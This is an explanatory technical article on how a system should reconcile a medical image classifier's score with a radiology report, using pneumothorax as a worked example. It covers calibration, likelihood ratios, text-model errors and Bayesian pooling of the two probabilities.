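# When a medical image classifier and a report disagree: combining the evidence and referring cases to a clinician

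## The two signals and the decision they feed

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a radiograph or scan and returns a number for each finding on a fixed list, such as a lung nodule, a fracture or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse). A radiology report is a radiologist's written description of what an image shows; a radiologist is a doctor who specialises in imaging. Many patients now have both a classifier result and a report. Software can turn each into a probability that the patient has a given finding, and the two probabilities usually support the same decision.

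The classifier and the report sometimes disagree. For example, the classifier's score may indicate a pneumothorax while the report reads "no pneumothorax". A system that uses both signals needs a rule for such cases, and its designers have to choose that rule in advance. To choose well, they need a few terms from diagnostic testing and a clear idea of where each signal comes from, since "the report" can mean several quite different documents.

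### What the classifier's number means

Developers train a classifier on thousands of labeled images, adjusting it until images with the finding tend to get higher scores than images without it. Products that use such classifiers are in regular clinical use. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared one that covers pneumothorax.

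The classifier's output usually runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability, but it may not be one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients it scores at 0.80 have the finding. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) provides an example from heart tracings. On an external test set of 4,092, the raw scores averaged 28.4%, although only 8.72% had the condition, a weakly pumping heart. The developers had given positive cases extra weight in training, which pushed every score up. A simple correction, fitted on separate data, lowered the average to 8.6% without changing the ranking of patients.

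Other models' confidence scores are less usable as probabilities. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* measured an average gap of 0.318 between a dental detector's confidence and its accuracy, and concluded that the confidence was good only for ranking. For pneumothorax, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found poor calibration on both public radiograph collections it used.

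The *image score* is the calibrated probability that the patient has the finding, given the classifier's output alone. A raw output of 0.80 becomes an image score only after someone has checked how often patients with that output had the finding.

### Four kinds of text

Radiology reports follow a fairly consistent structure. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, a consensus template for cancer imaging, has sections for clinical information, technique, comparison with earlier images, findings, and a closing impression that summarizes the main points. To use a report, a system needs a *text model*, software that extracts findings from free text and labels each one as present, absent or uncertain.

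The *report score* is the probability that the patient has the finding, given what the report says. It is easy to confuse with the text model's certainty about the wording. A text model may be 99% sure that a report rules out a pneumothorax, but the patient can still have one because radiologists miss some. The report score has to reflect how often they miss the finding. It also depends heavily on which document the system has.

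The most informative report is normally the radiologist's final report on the same image. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one hospital's workflow: a junior doctor drafts the report, a senior doctor checks and signs it, and the signed version goes into the hospital information system for others to act on. A trained person has therefore looked at the image and taken responsibility for the wording. But the radiologist and the classifier looked at the same image, so a poor exposure or a skin fold can mislead both.

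An earlier report describes a different image, so it can be correct but out of date. If a patient had a clear chest radiograph on Monday and a needle inserted into the chest on Tuesday, Monday's report is almost no help in judging whether the needle caused a pneumothorax. Software that retrieves "the latest report" without checking its date against the image will produce conflicts between the report and the classifier even when both are correct.

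The doctor who orders the examination writes the clinical history on the request form before the image exists, so it is evidence about the patient and contains no reading of the image. According to the review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020), it can include the current problem, past illnesses, medications, the suspected diagnosis and the question the doctor wants answered. Its quality varies. In one study in the review, researchers compared request forms with the fuller notes for 315 examinations and judged that gaps or mistakes on the form could have affected the interpretation of 135.

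The history also influences the final report, because the radiologist reads it. It seems to improve accuracy modestly. *Radiology reporting* cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists went from 77% to 80% accuracy on plain radiographs when they had the clinical information. But a wrong history can make a report less accurate, as happened in three of the five cases with incorrect information on the request in a CT study that Castillo and colleagues reviewed. These samples are tiny, but the mechanism is plausible enough that a designer shouldn't treat the history and the report as independent evidence.

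The newest kind of text is a draft written by AI. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes such drafts, in live use across a 12-hospital system. The model takes the radiograph, one earlier study for comparison and basic clinical data such as the reason for the examination, and produces a draft within seconds. The radiologist then edits and signs it. Until the radiologist signs, no clinician has taken responsibility for the text, so a disagreement between a classifier and the draft is between two programs that processed the same image.

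*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest radiograph study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Such averages can hide poor performance on subtle findings. Huang and colleagues examined nine urgent pneumothoraces that their drafting system had failed to flag. The radiologist had described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft had stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

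Commercial drafting tools are at different stages of development and approval. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature in development that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) includes Aidoc's claim that radiologists had a 3.3% rate of important discrepancies on chest radiographs with its investigational drafting tool, against 4.8% without it. The vendor's result is preliminary, and Huang and colleagues found no change in accuracy with their own tool. a2z Radiology AI announced European certification of a CT product that supports report drafting, but the product has no US clearance. As such tools spread, more signed reports will start as AI drafts, and a system that treats every signed report as an independent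 human reading will be wrong more often. It would help to record whether the radiologist started each report from a draft.

### Three ways to put image and text together

The simplest arrangement is a background check. The radiologist reads the image and signs the report as usual, and software compares the two afterwards, so the check does not slow the reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) evaluated such a system at two Dutch hospitals. A classifier calculated a probability for each finding, a rule-based text model extracted the findings from the signed report, and the software listed the mismatches for a radiologist to review. The check looks only for findings that the classifier detects and the report omits, so it will not catch a report that describes a pneumothorax where there is none.

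A second arrangement keeps two separate scores and combines them before anyone acts. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, call this late fusion. One model uses only the image, another uses only the other data, and a final step merges their predictions by averaging, voting or a small extra model trained on the two outputs. *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks for leveraging CT imaging* applied averaging, among other methods, to scans and patient records to diagnose clots in the lung. The alternatives are early fusion, which joins the inputs before a single model processes them, and joint fusion, which also trains the image-processing part together with the final model. The 2020 review found that none of the three consistently performed best. Regardless of its accuracy, late fusion has a practical advantage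 for detecting disagreement because the system can compare the two separate scores.

A vision-language model takes image and text together and answers in words. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, describe the usual design as an image module and a language module trained together on paired images and texts, such as radiographs and their reports. The same model may draft a report, answer a question about a scan or retrieve a matching case. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes investigational models that take in the current examination, the previous one and relevant clinical context.

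Combining the image and text in one model is convenient, but the model then resolves any conflict between them internally, and no one sees two separate numbers to compare. This matters more because the text can be unreliable. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* that clinical text may be incomplete, inconsistent or biased because of tired clinicians, earlier diagnostic assumptions or faults in the record system.

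### Prior, odds and the strength of a signal

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who have just had a chest procedure, 100 have a pneumothorax. The *prior* is the probability of the finding before either signal is known. It is usually the finding's frequency in the patient group, here 100 in 1,000, or 0.10. *Odds* express this probability as a ratio of patients with the finding to patients without it, here 100 to 900, or 1 to 9.

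A classifier flags every image that scores above some cut-off. If it flags 90 of the 100 patients with a pneumothorax, its *sensitivity* is 0.90. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 patients unflagged, its *specificity* is also 0.90. A flag is then nine times as likely in a patient with a pneumothorax as in one without (0.90 against 0.10), so its *likelihood ratio* is 9.

Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, explain the standard use, which is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the test. Prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9, become 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. Counting cases gives the same result, with 90 true flags and 90 false ones. Most people are surprised at first that a test that is right nine times in ten can produce flags that are right only half the time.

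Whether a likelihood ratio is conclusive depends on the prior probability of disease, so textbook guides to these ratios can mislead. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* repeats a common guide, that a ratio above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease. Huang and colleagues tested a pneumothorax alarm on AI drafts. It had a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%, and their counts imply a likelihood ratio above 1,000. But only 33 of 97,651 radiographs showed the kind of urgent, unexpected pneumothorax the alarm was for. The alarm flagged 78 radiographs, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax of some sort and only 24 showed that kind.

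Priors also differ between hospitals. In the Dutch study, reports mentioned a pneumothorax in 93 of 19,637 radiographs (about 0.5%) at the general hospital and 297 of 5,467 (about 5.4%) at the cancer centre. With those rates as rough priors, the invented flag with its likelihood ratio of 9 would mean a 4% chance of pneumothorax at the first hospital and a 34% chance at the second.

Sensitivity and specificity may change when the prior does. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how probable their clinical text made each finding. At a cut-off that gave 95% specificity overall, specificity for pneumothorax was 97.4% in the quarter of patients whose text made it least probable and 88.6% in the quarter whose text made it most probable. Among patients without a pneumothorax, false alarms were therefore more than four times as common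 in the second group. Patients who have just had a chest procedure are presumably closer to that group, so a specificity measured across all patients may overstate how well the classifier performs on the patients the ward is concerned about.

### One patient, two answers

One patient in the invented group has a chest radiograph after a chest procedure. In this example, again with illustrative figures, the prior is 0.10 and the image score is 0.80. The radiologist's final report on the same radiograph reads "no pneumothorax". The report score is 0.03, which means that about three of every 100 patients in this group with a report like hers turn out to have a pneumothorax. Both scores apply to patients in this group, so each already includes the 10% prior.

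Suppose the ward sends a doctor to the bedside whenever the probability reaches 0.20 and otherwise keeps the patient on routine observation. The ward would send a doctor if it used only the image score, but not if it used only the report score. The doctor would examine her and perhaps order another radiograph or prepare a chest drain. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.80 would lead to the same two decisions.

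A *disagreement* is a case like this one, in which the image score and the report score, each taken alone, would lead to opposite actions. Scores of 0.45 and 0.80 are far apart, but they are not a disagreement because, with this threshold, both would lead to sending the doctor.

The system can resolve disagreements by always following the same signal. The report is the natural default because a specialist examined the image and signed the report, but this rule ignores the classifier even when it might have caught something the specialist missed. Always following the classifier instead sends doctors to the bedside on every false alarm.

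The system can use a formula to combine both signals with the prior into a *pooled probability*, then apply the ward's threshold to it. This uses all the evidence and takes no clinician time. The result's reliability depends on the two scores and on the formula's assumption about how much their errors overlap. A pooled value in the middle of the scale also doesn't show whether two mild signals agreed or two strong ones conflicted.

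The system can also send the case to a clinician instead of deciding itself. This is *referral*, which the technical literature also calls deferral. If a system refers 20 of every 1,000 radiographs and each review takes three minutes, clinicians spend an hour on reviews per 1,000 radiographs. A radiologist has already read this patient's image once, so referral makes sense only if there is some reason to expect the second reading to go better than the first.

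## Checking that the disagreement is real

Some disagreements between an image score and a report score are real differences of interpretation. Others come from a mismatched file, a misread sentence, or a score that means something different in this group of patients. A clinician's judgement adds little when the conflict is clerical, and a formula that combines the two scores would carry the mistake into the pooled probability. The checks therefore come before the scores are combined, and most of them take little effort.

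### What disagreements turn out to be

In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) traced a set of disagreements to their causes. They ran a commercial classifier on 1,534 heart CT scans from one hospital to look for pulmonary emboli, which are blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors had ordered the scans for heart problems, so any clot was an incidental finding. A text model sorted the radiologists' reports by whether they described an embolus. The classifier flagged 27 scans. The text model found an embolus in 10 reports, all of them for flagged scans. That left 17 disagreements, each a flagged scan with an apparently negative report.

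A heart and chest radiologist with 20 years' experience then reread those scans with a junior colleague, without knowing either result. Five were false alarms by the classifier. In two, the original radiologist had reported the embolus and the text model had missed it. In the other ten, the original radiologist had missed the embolus.

Relying on the text model's reading of the reports would therefore have given the wrong answer in 12 of the 17 cases, and relying on the classifier would have done so in five. The numbers are small, though, and the ten missed emboli were all in the smaller branches of the lung arteries. Doctors disagree about how much the smallest emboli matter. Nobody reread the 1,507 scans that were negative on both counts, so the figures leave out any embolus that both the classifier and the radiologist missed.

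The mix of causes was quite different in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (Endler, Ouaret and colleagues, 2026). The 495 head CT scans came from patients who had just had a clot removed from a brain artery. Bleeding is a dangerous complication of that treatment, so the radiologists were looking for it. Two specialists set the reference diagnosis and found bleeding on 197 scans. The classifier detected bleeding on 189 of these (95.9%) and gave false alarms on 46 of the 298 scans without bleeding, a specificity of 84.6%. The routine reports described bleeding on 181 of the 197 (91.9%) and wrongly described it on 11 of the 298, a specificity of 96.3%.

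These totals give only a range for the number of disagreements, from 43 to 81, because they do not show how often the classifier and the report were wrong on the same scan. At least 57% of the disagreements were classifier false alarms, and at most 27% were bleeds that the radiologist missed. In the embolus study, the corresponding shares were 29% and 59%.

Attention probably explains part of the difference, since a radiologist reading a heart scan is not searching the lung arteries. The stroke radiologists also knew the treatment history and could see the classifier's output while they wrote, so they could dismiss its mistakes and pick up bleeds they might have missed alone. The specialists who set the reference could see both results too. The report figures fairly describe that hospital's practice, but they do not measure what the radiologists would have done without the classifier.

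Endler and colleagues also found that 19 of the classifier's 46 false alarms were blood vessels and 12 were patches of surviving brain in or beside the damaged area, which look bright by comparison. Surviving brain also accounted for seven of the radiologists' 11 false alarms. Whoever reviews disagreements can use a list like this to decide which look-alikes to rule out first.

The split can be even more lopsided in other tasks. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), 546 of 650 examinations had some discrepancy between the classifier and the report, and the radiologist who reviewed them agreed with the report in all but two. A designer can't assume that the causes will occur in the same proportions for a different finding or at a different hospital. Sorting even a few dozen local disagreements by cause would show whether the main problem is the classifier, the text model or the original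 reading.

### The same patient, image, side and finding

The first check is whether the two scores refer to the same examination. Matching on patient and date is not enough. In the stroke study, 78 of the 452 patients with a CT scan had a second one within the same 48 hours. A patient on a chest ward may have one radiograph before a drain goes in and another an hour after. Hospitals give each examination its own number, so the system should compare a classifier result only with the report that has the same number.

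Radiologists sometimes write "left" for "right", which can look like a disagreement with the classifier. Suppose the classifier marks air on the left and the report describes a right pneumothorax. A system that compares only the word "pneumothorax" will register agreement, and one that compares sides will register two disagreements, one for each lung, when the cause may be one wrong word. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* describes earlier software that compared the side named in the text with the side on the order or in the message data. Such rules can produce many false alarms. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* includes a comparison of tools on 898 reports flagged for possible side errors. A commercial text tool was correct on 36% of them and a newer generative AI tool on 97.4%, rising to 98.3% when the newer tool could also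 query the image.

The classifier and the report also need to refer to the same finding. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) points out that "fracture" in a chest report can refer to a rib or to a broken pacemaker lead, and that "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity" (an opacity is any abnormally white area on the image). If a classifier scores opacities and the radiologist has ruled out pneumonia, a high image score and a negative report can both be correct.

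### What the radiologist wrote

A report can affirm a finding, deny it, hedge about it or not mention it. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses these four states for nine chest findings, including pneumothorax, and compares each with a classifier's score. When the score is high, it applies the label "omission" whether the report denies the finding or never mentions it. That may be reasonable for detecting errors in reports, but combining probabilities requires treating the two cases separately, because a denial is evidence that someone looked for the finding, while the lack of any mention may not be.

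Reports often don't mention whether a finding is present or absent. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels that people assigned from images with labels that others assigned from reports. The two people working from images labeled all 650 cases for pneumothorax, but the two working from reports could label only 129 and 141 cases, about a fifth. Radiologists leave things out to keep reports short, and Rabaey and colleagues warn that treating everything unrecorded as absent can bias the data.

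When a report doesn't mention a finding, how strongly that suggests the finding is absent depends on why the doctor ordered the image. If a radiograph was taken specifically to look for a pneumothorax after a procedure, a radiologist would nearly always mention one, so leaving it out is probably close to stating that there is none. The omission is weaker evidence if the radiograph was ordered for a cough. With enough past cases, a designer can treat "not mentioned" as its own category and count how often those patients turned out to have the finding.

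Hedged wording needs similar treatment. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models compare sentences from chest radiograph reports and rank 42 common hedging phrases by how strongly each suggested that the finding was present. Two radiologists then assigned probabilities to the phrases at the ends of the ranking, averaging 0.17 for "less likely" and 0.84 for "most likely". The researchers placed other phrases on a curve between these points. Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases, and each agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of them.

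These numbers are useful, but they measure how readers interpret a phrase. Finding out how many patients with a "possible pneumothorax" in the report actually have one requires follow-up. Hedging also varies widely between findings. Radiologists hedged in 214 of 439 mentions of pneumonia in this collection but in only 11 of 908 mentions of pneumothorax. A designer working on pneumothorax could therefore send every hedged report to a person with little extra work, but for pneumonia that would be nearly half the mentions.

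### Whether the text model read it correctly

A crude search will count "No evidence of aortic dissection" as a positive report because it contains the words "aortic dissection". Language software has improved well beyond such searches, but *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) still describes denied and speculative mentions as a source of errors. It cites alert systems in which up to 40% of the highlighted terms were false positives, enough for clinicians to stop trusting them.

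A high overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, OpenAI's general language model, read reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb radiographs. It labeled each of 25 to 29 findings per report as present, absent or uncertain, and 98.6% of 61,488 labels were correct. Most of those labels were presumably easy, since a typical thumb has few of the listed abnormalities. Human checkers found uncertain wording in 238 reports across the test sets, and GPT-4o detected it in 147, missing nearly two in five. If the system labels an uncertain finding as absent, it can easily create a false disagreement between the report and the image classifier.

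Accuracy also changes between hospitals. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* ran two widely used text models, CheXpert and CheXbert, on the same reports. For an enlarged heart, their disagreement rate was 39.1% on one public collection and 13.7% on reports from US veterans' hospitals. At least one model must have been wrong each time they disagreed.

The embolus study gives a similar reason for caution. Its text model had detected 99.1% of positive reports in an earlier validation at several institutions, but it missed two of the 12 heart scan reports that described an embolus. If its detection rate were still 99.1%, it would miss two or more of 12 such reports only about 0.5% of the time. Radiologists may describe a clot they find unexpectedly on a heart scan differently from one they were asked to look for.

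Those two errors were a tiny fraction of 1,534 reports, but they were two of the 17 disagreements. We should expect text-model errors to be concentrated among the disagreements, which are the cases the system acts on, because an error creates a disagreement when the image and the report really do agree. Rereading the report is therefore worthwhile whenever a disagreement appears, even if the text model is very accurate on average. The system can help by showing the sentence from which it took the label. Someone more junior than a senior radiologist can do the rereading. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, a trained medical student checked the labels under a senior radiologist's supervision.

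### From a negative report to a probability

The most common mistake happens after the report has been read correctly. Someone takes the text model's 99% probability that the report states there is no pneumothorax, subtracts it from 100% and enters 0.01 as the report score. But the 99% is only about the report's wording, not about whether the patient has a pneumothorax.

The conversion needs three numbers: the prior, and the sensitivity and specificity of the reports themselves. Suppose that radiologists on the invented ward report 75% of pneumothoraces and correctly give a negative report to 98% of patients without one. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a pneumothorax, and 25 of these get a negative report. Of the other 900, 882 get a negative report. That makes 907 negative reports, 25 of them wrong, so the probability of a pneumothorax after a negative report is 25/907, or 0.028. This is where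 the example's report score of 0.03 comes from. As a formula:

report score after a negative report = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

The score can also account for the text model's uncertainty. With the same figures, a positive report would mean a probability of 0.81 (75 true positives and 18 false ones). If there is a 1% chance that the text model has misread a positive report as negative, the score becomes 0.99 × 0.028 + 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.035. Most of this risk comes from radiologists' misses, and a little comes from the possible misreading. Once a person has reread the report and confirmed that it is negative, the score returns to 0.028.

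Measured sensitivities and specificities for reports are hard to find, and they vary widely. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) compared the reports on 499 routine chest radiographs with a consensus reading that could also draw on other radiographs and CT scans. The reports identified seven of the ten pneumothoraces, and their specificity rounded to 100%. With a prior of 0.10, those rates also give a report score of about 0.03. Only 2% of the study's patients had a pneumothorax, and among those with a negative report the figure was about 0.6%. With only ten cases, detecting one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by ten percentage points.

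*Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* (Gipson, Tang and colleagues, 2022) has far more cases and a much less reassuring result. It covers 1,404 injured patients who had a chest radiograph taken while lying on their backs and a CT scan within 24 hours. The radiograph reports identified 57 of the 172 pneumothoraces seen on CT, a sensitivity of 33.1%, with a specificity of 99.4%. Of the 1,339 patients whose report was negative for pneumothorax, 115 had one, so a negative report lowered the risk only from 12.3% to 8.6%.

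If the invented patient had been lying down and the trauma figures applied to her, her report score would be 0.07 instead of 0.03. That is still below the ward's threshold of 0.20, so the disagreement would remain, but the report would be much weaker evidence against the classifier. The figures also depend on the reference test. CT shows small pneumothoraces that a radiograph may not, and Gipson and colleagues think most of the missed ones were probably small, though they did not record sizes. A designer has to decide whether "the finding" means any air at all or an amount that would change treatment, and then use the same definition for the prior, the image score and the report score.

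### Whether the image score fits this patient group

The image score needs a similar check against outcomes. The basic method is to take past patients from the same kind of ward, group them by score, and count how many in each group had the finding. The diagnosis should come from CT or follow-up where possible, because labels taken from reports would build the radiologists' misses into the image score.

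If the scores are off, a designer can often correct them without retraining the classifier. The usual methods work on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.50, positive above it and negative below. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to past cases whose diagnosis is known:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The slope a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with one number, T:

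corrected log-odds = raw log-odds / T

A T above 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.50, which helps when a classifier is overconfident in both directions. For example, a raw score of 0.94 is odds of about 16 to 1. A T of 2 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so the odds become about 4 to 1 and the score becomes 0.80. Whichever method the designer uses, they should fit it on cases that were not used to train the classifier, and test the result on a third set.

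A change in the prior needs its own correction. As Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, developers often train medical scores on purpose in groups where the finding is more common than it will be in use. A score that was well calibrated in such a group will be too high on the ward. The correction in odds form is:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

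Suppose the classifier was calibrated on a set in which half the images showed a pneumothorax, and it returns 0.80 for a patient on a ward where 10% of patients have one. The classifier's output gives odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the calibration set and are 1 to 9 on the ward, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. In a general clinic where 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, the same output would correspond to a probability of only 0.04. If the threshold were 0.20 and the report were negative, the correction would remove the disagreement for the clinic patient. For the corrected probability on the ward to be 0.80, the classifier would have had to return about 0.97.

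In log-odds, this correction adds a constant, so it is Platt scaling with *a* fixed at 1. A designer who has fitted *a* and *b* on the ward's own patients should not correct for the prior again, because the fit already includes that correction. When nobody knows the new frequency, someone has to estimate it first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses this problem.

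The formula assumes that the finding may be more or less common in the new group, but that patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Technical papers call this label shift. The assumption may well fail for pneumothorax. The classifier that Gipson and colleagues tested on injured patients detected only 39.2% of pneumothoraces, while a meta-analysis they cite gives a pooled figure of 70% for AI. They attribute the gap largely to differences in method, such as their use of CT as the reference, but think the patients' lying position may also have contributed. If a classifier was calibrated on patients standing up and the ward's patients are mostly lying down, a low image score may be less reassuring than the corrected number suggests, even with exactly the right prior. Local outcomes are the only real protection against this, so a designer without them should treat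 a prior-corrected score as provisional.

How accurate the calibration must be depends on how the scores are used. Flores and colleagues show that for a single yes-or-no decision, the score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. We can therefore establish that the invented case is a disagreement by knowing only that the image score is above 0.20 and the report score is below it. Combining the scores requires accurate values, because an image score of 0.80 that should have been 0.50 would distort the result.

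### When rescaling cannot help

A classifier that gave every patient on the ward a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them have a pneumothorax, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish one patient from another. The corrections above can improve calibration but not ranking.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of poor ranking. The researchers gave eight vision-language models single slices from brain MRI scans and asked each model whether the slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident it was from 0 to 100. They then considered a system that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and refers the rest to a clinician. For each model, they used the correct answers to test every possible threshold, looking for one that kept errors among the accepted answers to 5% or less.

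On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no threshold worked for any of the eight models. When the researchers allowed a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and none of the other models could keep more than 2.5%. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the outcomes, so a system that chooses its threshold in advance would be unlikely to do better.

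Across all the slices in the study, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it reported one that was not there. Temperature scaling could lower both figures to something more realistic, but it would lower them together. Platt scaling with a positive slope, temperature scaling and the prior correction all keep patients in the same order. Any threshold applied after rescaling therefore selects the same slices, with the same errors, as some other threshold would have selected before. Separate corrections for different patient groups can change the order between groups, but not within one.

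Rescaling would still help here. Realistic numbers would fall below the threshold for the 5% target, so the system would refer nearly everything instead of accepting answers it shouldn't. That would be safer, but it would save clinicians almost no work.

The choice of test patients can hide a model's errors. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also used 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers, where the only possible mistake is to report an abnormality. One model met the 5% target on these slices without referring any, yet it missed more than half of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients. The proportion of abnormal slices also affects how often a "yes" answer is wrong. On the glioma slices, 70% of which were abnormal, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices were abnormal and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 81% would be wrong.

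The exact figures deserve some caution. The reference labels were based on tumour outlines drawn using several types of MRI image, but the models were given one slice of one type, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable answers. The researchers repeated the test for four models on large abnormalities and on negative slices well away from any outlined area, and still found no threshold that met 5%. They also tested only the confidence that the models stated in words. Other studies they cite had better results with the models' internal probabilities.

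A designer can check for this fault before fitting any correction by comparing the scores of patients who had the finding with those of patients who did not. If the two sets largely overlap, the designer needs new information, which could come from a better model, another image or the report.

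## Combining two conflicting probabilities

Suppose that after all of these checks, the hypothetical patient's image score is still 0.80 and her report score is still 0.03. Four common formulas for combining the two scores give pooled probabilities from 0.11 to 0.53. The ward sends a doctor when the probability reaches 0.20, so the choice of formula can determine whether a doctor sees her.

### Bayes' rule for two signals

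With one signal, the odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio. With two signals we can multiply twice, as long as they are conditionally independent: once we know the true diagnosis, one signal's errors tell us nothing about the other's. On the ward, this means that radiologists must miss the same share of pneumothoraces among patients with high image scores as among patients with low ones. Their rate of false positive reports must also be the same in both groups. Then:

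pooled odds = prior odds × image likelihood ratio × report likelihood ratio

The system has scores instead of likelihood ratios, but it can recover one from the other. The image score already combines the prior with the image, so dividing the image odds by the prior odds gives the image's likelihood ratio. The same works for the report. If we put both into the formula, one of the priors cancels:

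pooled odds = image odds × report odds / prior odds

The division makes sure that the prior counts only once.

The patient's image odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4. Her report odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, and the prior odds are 1/9. Multiplying the image odds by the report odds and dividing by the prior odds gives pooled odds of about 1.11, or a probability of 0.53.

The combined probability is this high because the image is the stronger signal, even though 0.03 looks more extreme than 0.80. A signal's strength depends on how far it moves the odds from the prior. The image multiplied the prior odds by 36, while the report only divided them by 3.6. A negative report can't lower the odds much more than that on a ward where radiologists miss a quarter of pneumothoraces.

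Counting patients gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients on the invented ward, the classifier gives a score near 0.80 to 36 of the 100 with a pneumothorax and to nine of the 900 without one. Of these 45 patients, 80% have a pneumothorax. Radiologists miss a quarter of the 36, so nine of them get a negative report, as do almost all of the nine patients without a pneumothorax. About 18 patients therefore have both a score near 0.80 and a negative report, like the patient in our example, and about half of them have a pneumothorax. The exact proportion is 0.51. The formula gave 0.53 because it used a report score rounded up from 0.028 to 0.03.

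### Four rules, one patient

The table compares Bayes' rule with three simpler rules in three cases, all with an image score of 0.80. The first column of results is the running case. In the second, the report contains no information about pneumothorax, so the report score stays at the prior of 0.10. In the third, the report is positive, which on this ward means a report score of 0.81.

| Rule | Negative report (0.03) | Uninformative report (0.10) | Positive report (0.81) |
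|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule: multiply the odds, divide by the prior odds | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Multiply the odds only | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The second column is a useful test of any pooling rule. When a report contains no information, the rule should leave the image score unchanged, and only Bayes' rule does that.

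Multiplying the odds without dividing by the prior odds is a standard method. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, call it the Independent Opinion Pool and say it is optimal when the signals are conditionally independent and the prior is uninformed, with every outcome equally likely beforehand. For a yes-or-no finding, that means prior odds of 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. On the ward the prior odds are 1/9, so leaving out the division counts the low prior twice and makes the pooled odds nine times too low. This mistake is easy to make when borrowing a formula from research on balanced test sets.

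Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one score is right, the other is worthless, and nobody knows which. The average always lies between the two scores, so two signals that point the same way can never give a more confident result than the stronger one alone. Averaging may suit two versions of the same classifier, which use the same evidence, but it suits an image and a report less well because each can contain information that the other lacks.

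Averaging the log-odds is the same as applying Bayes' rule with each signal's evidence at half strength. Halving would be right if the two signals largely repeated each other, because using both at full strength would count the same evidence twice. But half is only a guess, because the overlap between a real image score and report score has to be measured from data.

When both signals are strongly positive, all four rules call for the doctor, so the choice of rule hardly matters. When the signals conflict, the evidence for and against nearly cancels, and small differences in how a rule weighs each side can change whether the result crosses the threshold. At the ward's threshold of 0.20, only the second rule would keep the patient on routine observation. At a threshold of 0.30, averaging the log-odds would keep her there too, and at 0.50 only Bayes' rule would call for the doctor.

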